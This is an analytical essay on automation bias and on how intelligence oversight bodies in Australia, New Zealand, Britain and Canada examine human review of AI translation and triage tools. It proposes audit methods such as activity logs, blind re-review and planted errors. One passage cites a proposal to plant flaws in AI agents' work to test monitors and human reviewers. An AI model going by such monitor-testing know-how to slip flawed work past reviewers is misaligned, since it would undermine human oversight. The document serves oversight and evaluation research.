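*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 therefore gained only two points from a tool that did far better on its own, which looks like under-reliance or clumsy use of a chatbot, not deference.

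GPT-4 came out in 2023, and models have become much better since, so a doctor today would have even less chance of improving on the best model's answer to a written case. By the same logic, an agency that gives its analysts a better model each year should expect their corrections to improve overall accuracy less and less, and eventually to reduce it.

But a written case favours the model, because it gives the model everything the doctor knows. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks. Even when a model reasons better than an intelligence analyst, she may have information it was never given, such as a port notice, a satellite image or a source's report.

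*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how staff at an American child welfare hotline used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which calls to investigate. A software fault made some of the scores wrong, and the staff were less likely to follow recommendations based on those scores. They didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about the families, and some of the scores evidently didn't fit it. A linguist who has the recording is in a similar position. An analyst who has only the model's English translation is closer to the doctor with the written case, except that she can't do the translation herself.

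### What raises and lowers deference

A good track record makes people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. First impressions count too. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than those who first saw its weaknesses. (The second group had the opposite problem and underestimated the system.)

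People also transfer trust from one AI system to another, according to another study in Romeo and Conti's review, although they don't usually assume that one colleague is reliable because another was. If an agency replaces a good translation model with an untried one, its linguists may trust the new model because the old one worked well.

Rare errors are hard to study because an experiment needs enough of them to measure how often people miss them. Dratsch and colleagues gave 12 wrong suggestions out of 40, and half the advice in the aircraft task was wrong. An analyst who sees one bad translation in two hundred has less practice at spotting errors and less reason to expect them. She would probably miss a larger share of errors than she would in a laboratory, though these experiments can't show how much larger.

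The effort needed to correct an AI has a more direct effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and people with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. So if a reviewer can approve an AI's output with one click but must fill in a six-field form to correct it, the agency has made errors more likely to survive, whatever its training course advises. Task difficulty also increased deference in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, where participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

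Time pressure has somewhat inconsistent effects. Romeo and Conti report an experiment in which people with less time for their final decision followed the AI's suggestion more closely, while people with longer to study the problem beforehand trusted themselves more. The effect was weaker for spatial puzzles, which people could reason through on their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of overturned right answers stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the experts' estimates seemed to end up further from the truth, which an inspector who counted only wrong acceptances would have missed.

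Expertise partly protects people from accepting an AI's errors. Kücking and colleagues (2024) studied 210 nurses and doctors who assessed wounds with an AI system. Those with better diagnostic skills or special training in wound care were less likely to agree with its errors, and those who saw more benefit in AI were more likely to. Among Dratsch's radiologists, experience reduced errors when the AI exaggerated the risk but did little when the AI underrated it. Another study in Romeo and Conti's review also found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than dismissing a false alarm. An experienced analyst may therefore be good at rejecting false alerts but not much better than a beginner at noticing what a summary left out.

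People who are sceptical of AI advice may still rely on it. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that radiologists rated advice as lower in quality if they believed it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. An agency therefore can't assume that reviewers who complain about a new model in a staff survey are checking its output properly.

Making people accountable has produced mixed results. In an older experiment with professional airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) similarly found that emphasising responsibility did not make people using software to select job applicants check more thoroughly, but warning them that the AI could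 be wrong did.

The pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signals on their instruments that had never been there, and they may have believed what they said. A linguist who approved a translation last month might likewise sincerely recall that the recording supported it, even if they never checked. An oversight body that relies on interviews could therefore record checks that nobody made.

### What carries over to classified work

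Analysts resemble the people who did best in these experiments. They are trained to weigh evidence, they do the same kind of task every day, and many have the specialist knowledge that helped the wound-care staff. A linguist who has the recording can also check a translation directly, as the cadets could check an aircraft's identification by looking at its wings. The comparison is weaker for a generalist with a summary of forty-one messages in a language she can't read.

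High stakes could make people defer to AI more or less. The Israeli personnel became more wary of the targeting aid as the risk to civilians rose. But Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people trusted a signalling system more in the high-risk condition, particularly under a heavy load, even though it was only 70% reliable. Perhaps people rely on a machine less when they fear causing harm and more when they fear missing something. Intelligence analysts have both fears, often about the same message.

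The biggest difference is what people learn afterwards. Horowitz and Kahn told participants after each practice round whether they had identified the aircraft correctly. People who got all five right later changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right. They had learned how good they were and adjusted how much they relied on the advice. A radiologist can learn something similar, more slowly, from biopsy results.

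An analyst who approves the translation "will leave on Thursday" may never learn that the agent said "should". The translation looks right if the ship leaves on Thursday, and if it leaves on Saturday, she can blame the weather or assume that the agent changed his mind. Unless someone replays the recording, the error goes unnoticed and she counts the translation as another that the model got right. Each undetected error can therefore make the model's record look better to her, and a good record is one reason people check less.

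## What oversight bodies have examined and found

The overseers of Australia's and New Zealand's intelligence agencies have published reviews of how those agencies use AI. Britain's overseer has written a framework for asking about AI during inspections, and Canada's opened a review in October 2025. Most of this work concerns policies, committees and records, and very little of it concerns what people reviewing a model's output do when the model is wrong. An inspector who replays a recording could tell an analyst that a translation was wrong, and she can't correct her habits if she never learns of the error.

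### What makes AI hard to oversee

The oversight bodies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) exchange views through the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC). In September 2023 a FIORC working group wrote a paper on overseeing AI. In *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (2024), Brendan Horsley, New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, relayed three of the challenges the group had identified.

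Oversight bodies lack expertise in AI. Little training exists for people who oversee it, and they compete with companies and universities for recruits. Candidates with the right skills may want higher pay or flexible hours, or may fail to get a security clearance. An inspector who doesn't know what errors translation models make is unlikely to ask whether anyone has warned the linguists that a model tends to turn "should" into "will".

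The standard an agency should meet is also unclear. The five countries have different laws and guidance, and much of the guidance exempts intelligence agencies. If an inspector found that reviewers catch 40 of every 100 wrong translations, she could report the number but would have no agreed rule for calling it a failure, and the agency could argue that catching some errors is better than catching none.

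The third challenge is transparency. An oversight body can examine a tool only if it knows that the agency has it, and the agency may be unable to explain how the tool reached a result. If a New Zealand agency used a tool from a Five Eyes partner, its own staff might understand little about how it worked. Horsley added that nothing required agencies to identify analysis derived from AI. An inspector who picked up the report on the shipping agent would then have no sign that a model had supplied the words "will leave on Thursday", and so no reason to ask who had checked them. (The United States adopted a narrow labelling rule two months later, for reports based solely on AI, and dropped it in June 2026.)

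### Australia put its questions in writing

On 24 January 2024 Christopher Jessup, Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, wrote to the heads of six agencies to open a preliminary inquiry into their use of AI. The six include the country's domestic security, foreign intelligence and signals intelligence agencies. Jessup wanted to know whether the agencies were using AI legally, properly and in keeping with human rights, how AI might affect his office's work, and whether a fuller inquiry was needed. His office sent written questions, followed up where necessary, and finished the inquiry on 19 April.

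Jessup (2024), in *Preliminary Inquiry*, reported no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights. Some agencies were much further ahead with AI than others. The agencies used it mainly to help analysts make sense of large, unstructured datasets. None used AI to act or decide on its own, though a few wanted to explore more autonomous systems. Some had set up ethics boards. Some also used AI to monitor and audit their AI models, although a model and the one checking it may both fail on the same material.

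Jessup gave automation bias one sentence, calling it an additional challenge in which over-reliance on AI "could devalue human critical evaluation". The measures described after that mostly address bias in the model, which is a different problem. Agencies were examining their training data for such bias and had adopted ethical principles. Better training data may reduce a translation model's errors, but it won't help a linguist notice those that remain. It may even make the linguist less watchful, since people check accurate systems less carefully.

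Jessup also took the agencies' answers as a sign of the importance they placed on human judgement. Written answers are decent evidence of an agency's policies and of what its managers believe happens. But managers may not know what a linguist does late in the afternoon with sixty translations left, so their answers are poor evidence of it. An agency can sincerely value human judgement while its staff approve nearly everything.

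A letter was a sensible way to start the inquiry, because its legal purpose was to establish whether to look further. Jessup decided against looking further because of how the agencies were using AI and the practices they had in place, but the office knew about those practices largely from the agencies themselves. Jessup identified no concerns, but expressly made no findings about legality or propriety. Jessup also did not examine whether the agencies' human review works, so the report is not proof that it does.

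The report ends with three recommendations:

- Agencies should keep refining their governance, policies and approval processes for AI.
- They should keep looking for ways to make AI systems more transparent and easier to audit.
- They should keep talking to policymakers, so that new laws and frameworks on AI fit the agencies' work or at least don't rule it out.

The second could eventually help an inspector of human review, since a system that is easy to audit might keep the model's translation alongside the linguist's corrections. The third is slightly odd advice from an overseer. Jessup gave it because people tend to write AI frameworks for public-facing services, and these frameworks fit covert work badly. That is true, but the agencies needed little encouragement to argue for rules that suit them.

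### New Zealand: a finding and an impression

Horsley's second review covered the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service, which deals with threats such as terrorism and espionage, and the Government Communications Security Bureau, the country's signals intelligence agency. It examined how the agencies assess, approve and deploy AI systems, their policies, and how they check their own compliance. The full report is classified. In June, Horsley published a three-page summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which leaves out technical capabilities and operations and does not explain how the office gathered its evidence.

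Horsley judged that both agencies had approached AI cautiously, and was "reassured to find" that neither had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. The agencies used AI to speed up time-consuming work, such as triaging large or complex data for people to analyse.

The reassurance depends on what counts as a decision. Ranking the shipping agent's message 6,000th may not count as one, just as it may not under Britain's rules on automated decisions. An agency could therefore leave the ranking entirely to a model and still say that it does not rely on AI output for decisions. Horsley probably meant that neither agency acted on a model's output without a person first exercising judgement, but his statement does not establish how much judgement the person applied.

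On that point, Horsley reported only an "impression" that staff in both agencies understood that a person must verify what the machine produces and consider its accuracy and reliability. That is weaker than a finding, and it concerns what staff understand, not what they do. The students in Skitka's study understood that their gauges were always right, but mostly followed the computer's advice anyway. The classified report may contain firmer evidence, since it discusses the agencies' guidance on training and on human review and validation. But Horsley probably would not have written "impression" if the office had measured how often reviewers catch errors.

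The findings about paperwork are more reliable, because an inspector can establish them by reading the files. Horsley found guidance on AI scattered across the agencies' document systems and warned that vital information could get lost as the agencies add tools. Horsley said they should keep one authoritative, current and easily found source on each tool. Some documents also needed improvement, especially in how they described risks, and the agencies said they were filling some of the gaps.

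Reviewers depend on records of each tool's known weaknesses. Suppose the developers of a translation model tested it on one dialect and noted, in a folder that only they use, that it does badly on another. The linguist who reviews its output has the original recording, the skill and perhaps the time to check it, but she doesn't know when to be suspicious. A group of technical, legal and other specialists inside the two agencies is now drawing up a risk framework for AI and a central register of the systems in use. If the register includes known weaknesses and linguists can open it, it could help them as much as it helps an inspector.

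New Zealand's law does not prompt anyone to ask about human review or automation bias. The Intelligence and Security Act 2017 does not mention AI, so the lawfulness of a tool depends on what the agency does with it. For example, an agency needs a warrant for covert surveillance of a private place, but the warrant authorises the surveillance and not the AI that processes the information collected.

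### What British inspectors ask about

In 2024 IPCO developed a "scope of interest" in AI, announced in March 2025, that guides the questions its inspectors ask the authorities they visit (IPCO, 2025). IPCO is mainly interested in whether AI lets an authority investigate more people and how AI changes the intrusion on people's privacy, including the privacy of people whose data the authority collects by accident.

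IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes a framework that covers AI used to help an authority apply for a warrant, carry out what the warrant permits, analyse the data, or decide what to keep, share and delete. It also covers AI features inside commercial software, which an agency might not think to list. The framework now informs the inspection programme, which comprised 393 inspections in 2024. The report's chapter on technology gives no results from the framework, but promises an update in the following year's report.

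An inspector who keeps to those two interests could overlook a bad translation, because translating "should" as "will" doesn't put more people under investigation or intrude further on the shipping agent's privacy. She would get to translation errors sooner with help from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, whose outside experts advise the commissioner and sometimes join inspections, including at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ in 2024.

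IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel published the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a list of questions for anyone judging whether an AI model is the right tool for a task. The questions cover the initial idea, the model's development and operation, and the use of its results. The aid builds on the CETaS questions about privacy, and it is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality. According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page, much of the panel's advice is too sensitive to publish, so inspectors may have more pointed questions than these.

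One question is how far people need to inspect the data or the results, and whether they can, given how much the model produces and how fast. An agency could answer the second part by comparing the workload with its staff's time. Suppose a model translates 3,000 recorded messages a day, and a linguist needs five minutes to replay each one. Checking all of them would take 250 hours, or about 31 linguists working eight hours on nothing else. If the agency has six linguists, they can replay 576 messages, or 19%. An inspector could then use these figures, without observing the work, to show that a claim to check every translation against the recording is false.

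The calculation can rule out genuine review but cannot confirm it. If the agency had 40 linguists, they would have enough time to replay everything, but they might not do it. Still, this is the most useful question about human review that any Five Eyes overseer has published, because it requires the agency to compare two numbers it should know.

The panel also asks who has access to the results, and what training ensures that they use the AI appropriately and understand its limitations. This covers more people than the model's direct users. The linguist may have taken a course on the translation model, but the translation also goes to the analyst, her editor and eventually a customer in another department, who may not know that a model was involved. To judge whether training ensures appropriate use, an inspector would need some evidence of what people did differently after a course, because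 a certificate shows only that they attended.

The panel also asks about what it calls model chains, that is, whether one model's results go directly, with no person in between, into another model's analysis or training data, the same model's retraining data, or datasets that may later be collected for that model. In the shipping example, the translation goes to a model that writes the summary. If no one checks the translation first, the summary will repeat "will leave on Thursday", and a reviewer who compares the summary with the translation will find that the two agree.

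Retraining is worse because it can make the error permanent. If the agency trains this year's model on last year's approved translations, every "will" that a tired linguist let through becomes an example of correct translation. The approvals would make the data look vetted. The new model would then be more likely to repeat the mistake, and a test against those translations would score it as correct.

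The panel also asks whether human judgement is involved when a result triggers more data collection or another AI tool. A wrong translation in a background file does limited harm, but if it automatically adds the phone number of the agent's customer to a monitoring list, it widens surveillance before anyone has reviewed the translation.

The panel says that its questions have no correct or incorrect answers, so an agency doesn't fail by admitting that its linguists can't keep up. An inspector could still use the admission. If the agency needs people to check the results and knows they can't, someone must have decided to go ahead anyway, and the inspector can ask to see the reasons.

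### When checking is itself an intrusion

At the end of its list, the panel asks whether any human inspection of data is "minimal and feasible". Concern about automation bias is a reason for people to inspect more data, but concern about privacy is a reason to inspect less, because a linguist who replays a private call is a stranger listening to it. An agency has to address both concerns, and it may find that the privacy argument also supports the cheaper option, which is less inspection.

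How serious the conflict is depends on what the reviewer checks. Once an agency has selected the shipping agent's message, translated it and put it in a report, several people have already read his words. A linguist who replays the call intrudes a little more, and less if she plays only the sentence the report relies on. The risk of boarding the wrong ship easily justifies this.

Checking what a triage model discards is much harder to justify. Suppose one in a thousand discarded messages matters. An analyst who reads 200 at random has an 18% chance of finding at least one that matters. To have a 95% chance, she must read about 3,000, nearly all of them private messages of people the agency has no interest in. She could read only the messages that just missed the cutoff, which are more likely to be relevant, but then she would never reach a message ranked far below it, such as number 6,000.

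One of the panel's questions about the initial idea for a model is whether more intrusion during training and testing could lead to less during operation. Suppose analysts would skim 500 messages a day without a triage model and read 40 with one. People would then see 460 fewer messages a day, which would offset a single test in which someone reads 3,000 within seven working days, at least if one simply counts the messages.

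There are two objections to counting that way. First, the people whose messages an analyst reads for the test are not the ones who benefit from it, and none of them agreed to this. Second, the agency may use the time it saves to investigate more people, which is one of the effects IPCO is watching for. A commissioner could reasonably approve the test and still want to know how analysts will use that time.

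Agencies can avoid some of the conflict by testing with invented data. Horsley notes that a New Zealand agency needs no authorisation to try out a tool on dummy data, since that is lawful anyway. Invented messages don't intrude on anyone's privacy, and an agency could use them to test its reviewers as well as its models. They are easier to write for translation than for triage, which is difficult because real people send such varied messages.

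The case for minimal inspection also leaves out the intrusions that errors cause. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes a case from IPCO's annual report for 2025, published in October 2026. A GCHQ method for discovering unknown suspects proved unreliable for users of one unusual internet application and wrongly linked a small number of innocent people to terrorism. Officers stopped people at ports or airports five times, detaining them, copying their devices and taking their biometrics. This was far worse for each of them than having an analyst read a few messages.

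Martin's account does not indicate that AI was involved, but the case shows why a more careful reviewer might not have helped. IPCO accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem, and an analyst who checked the same data with the same misunderstanding of the application would probably have reached the same wrong answer. More inspection justifies the further loss of privacy only where the inspector can detect the machine's errors.

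Agencies' security rules restrict raw recordings to a few people, which protects the speakers' privacy as well as the agency's secrets. Many reviewers of a translation will therefore never hear the original, so their review intrudes less on the speakers but is also less likely to catch translation errors. If an agency defends this restriction on privacy grounds, it should stop describing approval of the English text as a check on the translation.

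### What Canada's review could add

On 27 October 2025 Marie Deschamps, who chairs Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), told ministers in a letter that the agency was starting a review of AI in national security work. According to the letter, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), NSIRA will examine how departments define, use and govern AI, to create a baseline that will guide later reviews and highlight gaps or risks. NSIRA does not appear to have published its findings yet.

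The letter lists more kinds of evidence than Australia's inquiry used. NSIRA may ask for documents, written explanations, briefings, interviews, surveys and access to systems, and it may inspect some systems independently. Surveys and interviews would show what reviewers believe about their own checking, but such beliefs can be wrong. In one experiment, airline pilots remembered seeing confirming signals that never existed. Access to a system could reveal more. If the software records when a linguist opened a translation, whether she played the recording and what she changed, NSIRA could compare her account with the log.

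According to Horsley, the Communications Security Establishment built its own translation tool and introduced it in late 2022, and its analysts can use it for more than 100 languages. The agency seems unlikely to have fluent reviewers for all of them. NSIRA could ask how many translations the tool produced in each language last year, and how many staff could have judged them.

But the review may be too broad to study a linguist's corrections. The letter went to the heads of the intelligence services and also to officials such as the presidents of the Public Health Agency and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency. The team may spend most of its time finding out what more than twenty organisations mean by "artificial intelligence".

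At a meeting in London in October 2025, the British, Australian, New Zealand and Canadian oversight bodies described their work on AI to each other, and all members of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC) undertook to keep sharing good practice. FIORC's summary, *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*, mentions no American contribution to the AI oversight session, although the inspector general for the US intelligence community is a member. The next meeting is due in Wellington in December 2026.

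### The case for starting with governance

None of the three documents, Jessup's report, Horsley's summary and IPCO's published account of its work on AI in 2024, gives figures for how often reviewers agree with the AI, how often they catch its errors or how long they spend on an output. These reviews support conclusions about what agencies have written down, what they say they do and, in New Zealand, how well they keep their records, but not about whether human reviewers are checking the outputs.

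Even so, it makes sense to begin with governance. Overseers can't test how well people review a tool's output if they don't know the tool exists, so they first need a register of tools. Records must also come early. If translation software doesn't keep the model's original translation, for example, inspectors can't later tell what a linguist changed. Logging is also much easier to add before many people depend on the software. Horsley sees an opportunity because the agencies are still at an early stage and can build procedures for independent oversight into their systems now. Horsley has begun discussing with them how to do this.

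Testing analysts' behaviour too early could also waste effort. Some agencies had barely started using AI in 2024, and today's models make fewer and different mistakes, so even a careful measurement of how analysts handled that year's models would be a poor guide to how they handle current ones.

Examining governance also costs little, which matters to bodies with small budgets. IPCO received £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, while demand for its work grew. It has warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. In the IPCO press release *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report*, the commissioner said that overseeing AI demands more technical expertise. Buying the software that agencies use would not remove that need. Australia's inspector-general does not currently use AI for oversight work, according to a statement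 reproduced on APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security* page. IPCO has begun looking for ways to use AI and promises to keep "a human in the loop", so it may eventually have to answer the same question about its own AI use that it asks GCHQ.

The argument weakens with time because it rests on AI use being limited. UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers* reported in 2025 that IPCO itself expects AI to have an early and significant effect on intelligence work. Privacy International thinks the new tools may change surveillance as much as the spread of the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s. Reviewers' habits also form early. Unless an agency measures its reviewers in the first months of a new tool, it will have no baseline for telling whether they check less as they come to trust it.

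A measurement can also be small. In 2024, Jessup listed translation among the benefits of AI. If any of the six Australian agencies was already using AI to translate recorded speech, one linguist from outside the team could have replayed the recordings behind a hundred approved translations in a little over eight hours.

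## How to test whether reviewers are really checking

An inspector who rechecks a hundred approved translations can estimate how many errors got past the reviewers. To judge the reviewers, she also needs to know how many errors they faced and how many they caught. The best way to find out is to plant errors in the agency's own work. The easiest methods, such as reading policies and interviewing staff, provide the weakest evidence.

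### Interviews and activity logs

A written policy is evidence only of what managers wanted, but it gives the inspector a standard to hold the agency to. If the policy requires linguists to play every recording, and the software's records show that they played one in six, she can report that they didn't follow it.

In interviews, reviewers can describe their working conditions, such as how many items they get in a day, which dialects the model handles badly and what happened to the last colleague who held up a report. They are worse at judging their own checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. The participants were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault. A linguist who reads each translation for fluency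 could be just as confident. An inspector will learn more by asking about the last three translations the linguist rejected, because the inspector can compare the answer with the file.

Activity logs record what a reviewer opened, played and changed, and when. They are most useful for proving that a check did not happen. A linguist who approved the translation of a five-minute recording after 40 seconds can't have listened to all of it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the median review time with the time available for a decision. The available time should be longer than a competent reviewer needs. An inspector could make a similar comparison for a whole team in an afternoon.

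Logs are much weaker evidence that a check did happen. The recording may have played while the linguist was away from her desk, and her edit may have changed only a comma. Even close attention doesn't guarantee that she noticed the error. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched screens of similar-looking letters for a rare T or O. In the ordinary version of the task, the students missed 32% of the targets, and in almost half of those misses they had looked straight at the target. Likewise, a perfect log could show that the linguist played the two seconds in which the agent says "should", though she still approved "will".

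Logs also become less informative once managers use them to judge people. If a unit must show four minutes of playback for each recording, some linguists will leave recordings running without listening. Slowing people down may not help much either. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a forced delay before answering did not eliminate people's tendency to miss rare targets.

### Why a 98% agreement rate means so little

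The agreement rate is the share of model outputs that reviewers accept unchanged. Agencies can calculate it easily, but a high rate, like the 95% among Spanish police officers who used VioGén, can come from either an accurate model or reviewers who don't check the outputs.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 translations, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers reject 20. If the reviewers listened carefully, all 20 rejected translations might be wrong. If they rejected translations at random, to look busy or because a phrase sounded odd, only about one of the 20 would be wrong, since one in 20 of all the translations is wrong.

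| | All 20 rejections are errors | Rejections are random |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 20 of 50 | About 1 of 50 |
| Error-catch rate | 40% | About 2% |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 | About 19 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 30 | About 49 |

The agreement rate is more useful if the inspector also knows the model's error rate, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the two. Here reviewers reject 2% of outputs and the model gets 5% wrong, so they can't be catching more than 40% of its errors. The inspector can work this out without knowing which translations they rejected. But a rejection rate of 5% would not prove that they were doing well, because fifty random rejections would catch only two or three errors.

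Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If the agreement rate rises from 94% to 98% in a year, the linguists may have stopped listening or the agency may have bought a better model.

### Judging the same evidence twice

In a blind re-review, someone judges the same evidence without seeing the model output or the first decision. For example, a linguist from another unit translates the shipping agent's recording herself, and the inspector then compares her translation with the approved one.

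The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, uses this method for firearms. Normally a second examiner can see the first examiner's notes while verifying the conclusion. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre hides those notes in some cases, so that the second examiner has to reach a conclusion from the bullets and cartridge cases alone. A manager compares the two conclusions before the examiners discuss them.

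Re-reviewing the rejected outputs is a quick first test. The example above has only 20, so a linguist spending five minutes on each could replay them all in under two hours. If all 20 are errors, the reviewers can recognize errors, though they may still be missing many. If only one is an error, their rejections are no use for identifying errors.

Rechecking approved outputs takes far more work. The careful reviewers let through 30 errors among 980 approved translations, while the random ones let through about 49. A sample of 100 would contain about three errors for the careful reviewers and five for the random ones, and chance could easily reverse the order. Replaying 100 recordings can therefore reveal a very high error rate, but it can't reliably distinguish a mediocre team from a useless one.

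*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways for AI companies to track how much of their research AI does, suggests a less demanding supplement. For each defect, the company would record whether someone found it during review, after review but before use, or only after use. An intelligence agency could do the same, but the result would overstate how many errors its reviewers catch. If linguists caught 40 errors last year and ten more came to light later, the catch rate would appear to be 80%. The true rate is lower because the calculation omits errors that nobody noticed, and errors in intelligence work can go unnoticed for many reasons.

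Blind re-review finds the model's real errors, including kinds that nobody expected. Its main drawback is the time it takes. If 5% of translations are wrong, the inspector needs to listen to about 1,200 recordings, or 100 hours of audio, to find 60 errors.

### Planted errors and the airport precedent

A seeded-error test avoids that search. The inspector places known errors among real or realistic outputs and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports have done something similar for years, because real bombs and guns are so rare in baggage that screeners get little practice at finding them. Rarity itself also makes people more likely to miss a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

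Threat image projection, or TIP, inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or explosive into the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to spot it and then learns that it was a test. The system records each screener's hit rate, the proportion of inserted threats they find. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The European Data Protection Supervisor has suggested TIP as a model for keeping people alert when they supervise automated decisions.

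TIP is meant to keep screeners alert and to measure how well they do. The evidence that it keeps them alert is encouraging but narrow. In the eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised the detection of real ones from 68% to about 76%. In another of Becker's experiments, students searched for two kinds of target, and when every planted target was of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. An agency that planted only mistranslated verbs might therefore train its linguists to check verbs without making them more attentive to names or dates. Planted cases also may not be the best way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

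TIP scores probably overstate how well screeners perform. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at a European airport. They also asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the images. About a third contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was worst for loose items in trays (65% of images) and minor for bags (8%). By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure probably comes from undercover tests in 2015 that covered equipment and procedures as well as staff, so the gap between the two figures exaggerates how much TIP overstates screeners' performance.

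Who runs the test can also affect the results. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had local staff arrange covert tests in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. When it hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. One small airport struggled to find testers its screeners would not recognise.

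GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports sent the TSA no TIP results in 2013. Some had new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, so TIP had been off there for an extended period. An overseer who relies on an agency's own testing should first check whether the tests are still running.

Forensic laboratories have shown that planted cases can work with paperwork and expert judgement, which are closer to intelligence work than reading X-rays is. Between 2015 and 2018, Houston's quality staff submitted 973 invented cases, with fake names, real Houston addresses and police packaging. Analysts recognised 51 of them as tests, about one in 20. Disguise matters because people do better on announced tests. Hundl and colleagues describe a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false matches and missed more true ones on samples that looked like routine work than on declared tests.

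*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November 2026 policy paper, proposes that AI companies plant flaws in the work of their own AI agents and measure how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have let outsiders test the monitors this way, but the paper reports that nobody has yet published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

It is hard to write planted errors that test reviewers well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, ten in each. The models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. Deleting text produced subtler errors, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. In an intelligence summary, the inspector could delete the shipping agent's condition that the paperwork must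 clear. Every remaining sentence would be true, so the reviewer would have to open the translations to notice the gap.

The ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, mentions a more deceptive option called mystery shopping, in which the system gives a reviewer deliberately misleading information when she disagrees with the AI. An inspector could use this to see whether a linguist who has corrected "will" to "should" keeps her correction after a message says the model is 99% confident. This would test her independence rather than her hearing. It might also teach her to distrust genuine messages, so an agency should probably try it only in an exercise.

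### How many errors are enough

Suppose an inspector plants 60 errors and reviewers catch 42. The catch rate in the test is 70%, but another 60 errors might have given a different result. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 19 times in 20, runs from roughly 57% to 80%. The result is therefore consistent with both an agency's promise to catch three-quarters of errors and an inspector's suspicion that the true rate is 60%.

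A perfect score on a test with 60 errors can't rule out a miss rate of about 5%, because reviewers who missed 5% of errors would still catch all 60 about one time in 20. If a model made 10,000 errors a year, that miss rate would leave 500 of them in finished work.

To halve the width of the interval, the inspector must plant about four times as many errors. If reviewers catch 168 of 240 planted errors, the interval narrows to roughly 64% to 75%. She may decide the extra precision isn't worth the trouble, since any rate between 57% and 80% already disproves a claim that people catch nearly everything.

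The samples are far too small to grade individuals. If ten linguists each receive six errors, one who normally catches 70% has about a one-in-four chance of catching three or fewer, while an equally skilled colleague might catch all six. If most of the misses come from two or three people, the interval also understates the uncertainty in the team's result, because a different group of ten might include no one like them.

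### What triage throws away

None of these tests would find a relevant message that triage software kept from the reviewers. Suppose the software sorts 100,000 messages, passes 1,000 to analysts and discards the other 99,000. The analysts find 300 relevant messages, but another 99 are among the discards. The agency could correctly report that 99.9% of its discards were irrelevant, even though it had lost about a quarter of the relevant messages.

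To find out how many relevant messages were discarded, someone has to read a sample of the discards. One in every 1,000 is relevant, so a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three. Scaling up from three gives the correct total of 99, but because the count is so small, the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 290. The share of relevant messages that reached the analysts could therefore be anywhere from 51% to 94%. That range is wide, but the inspector could not have estimated the share at all from only the messages the analysts received.

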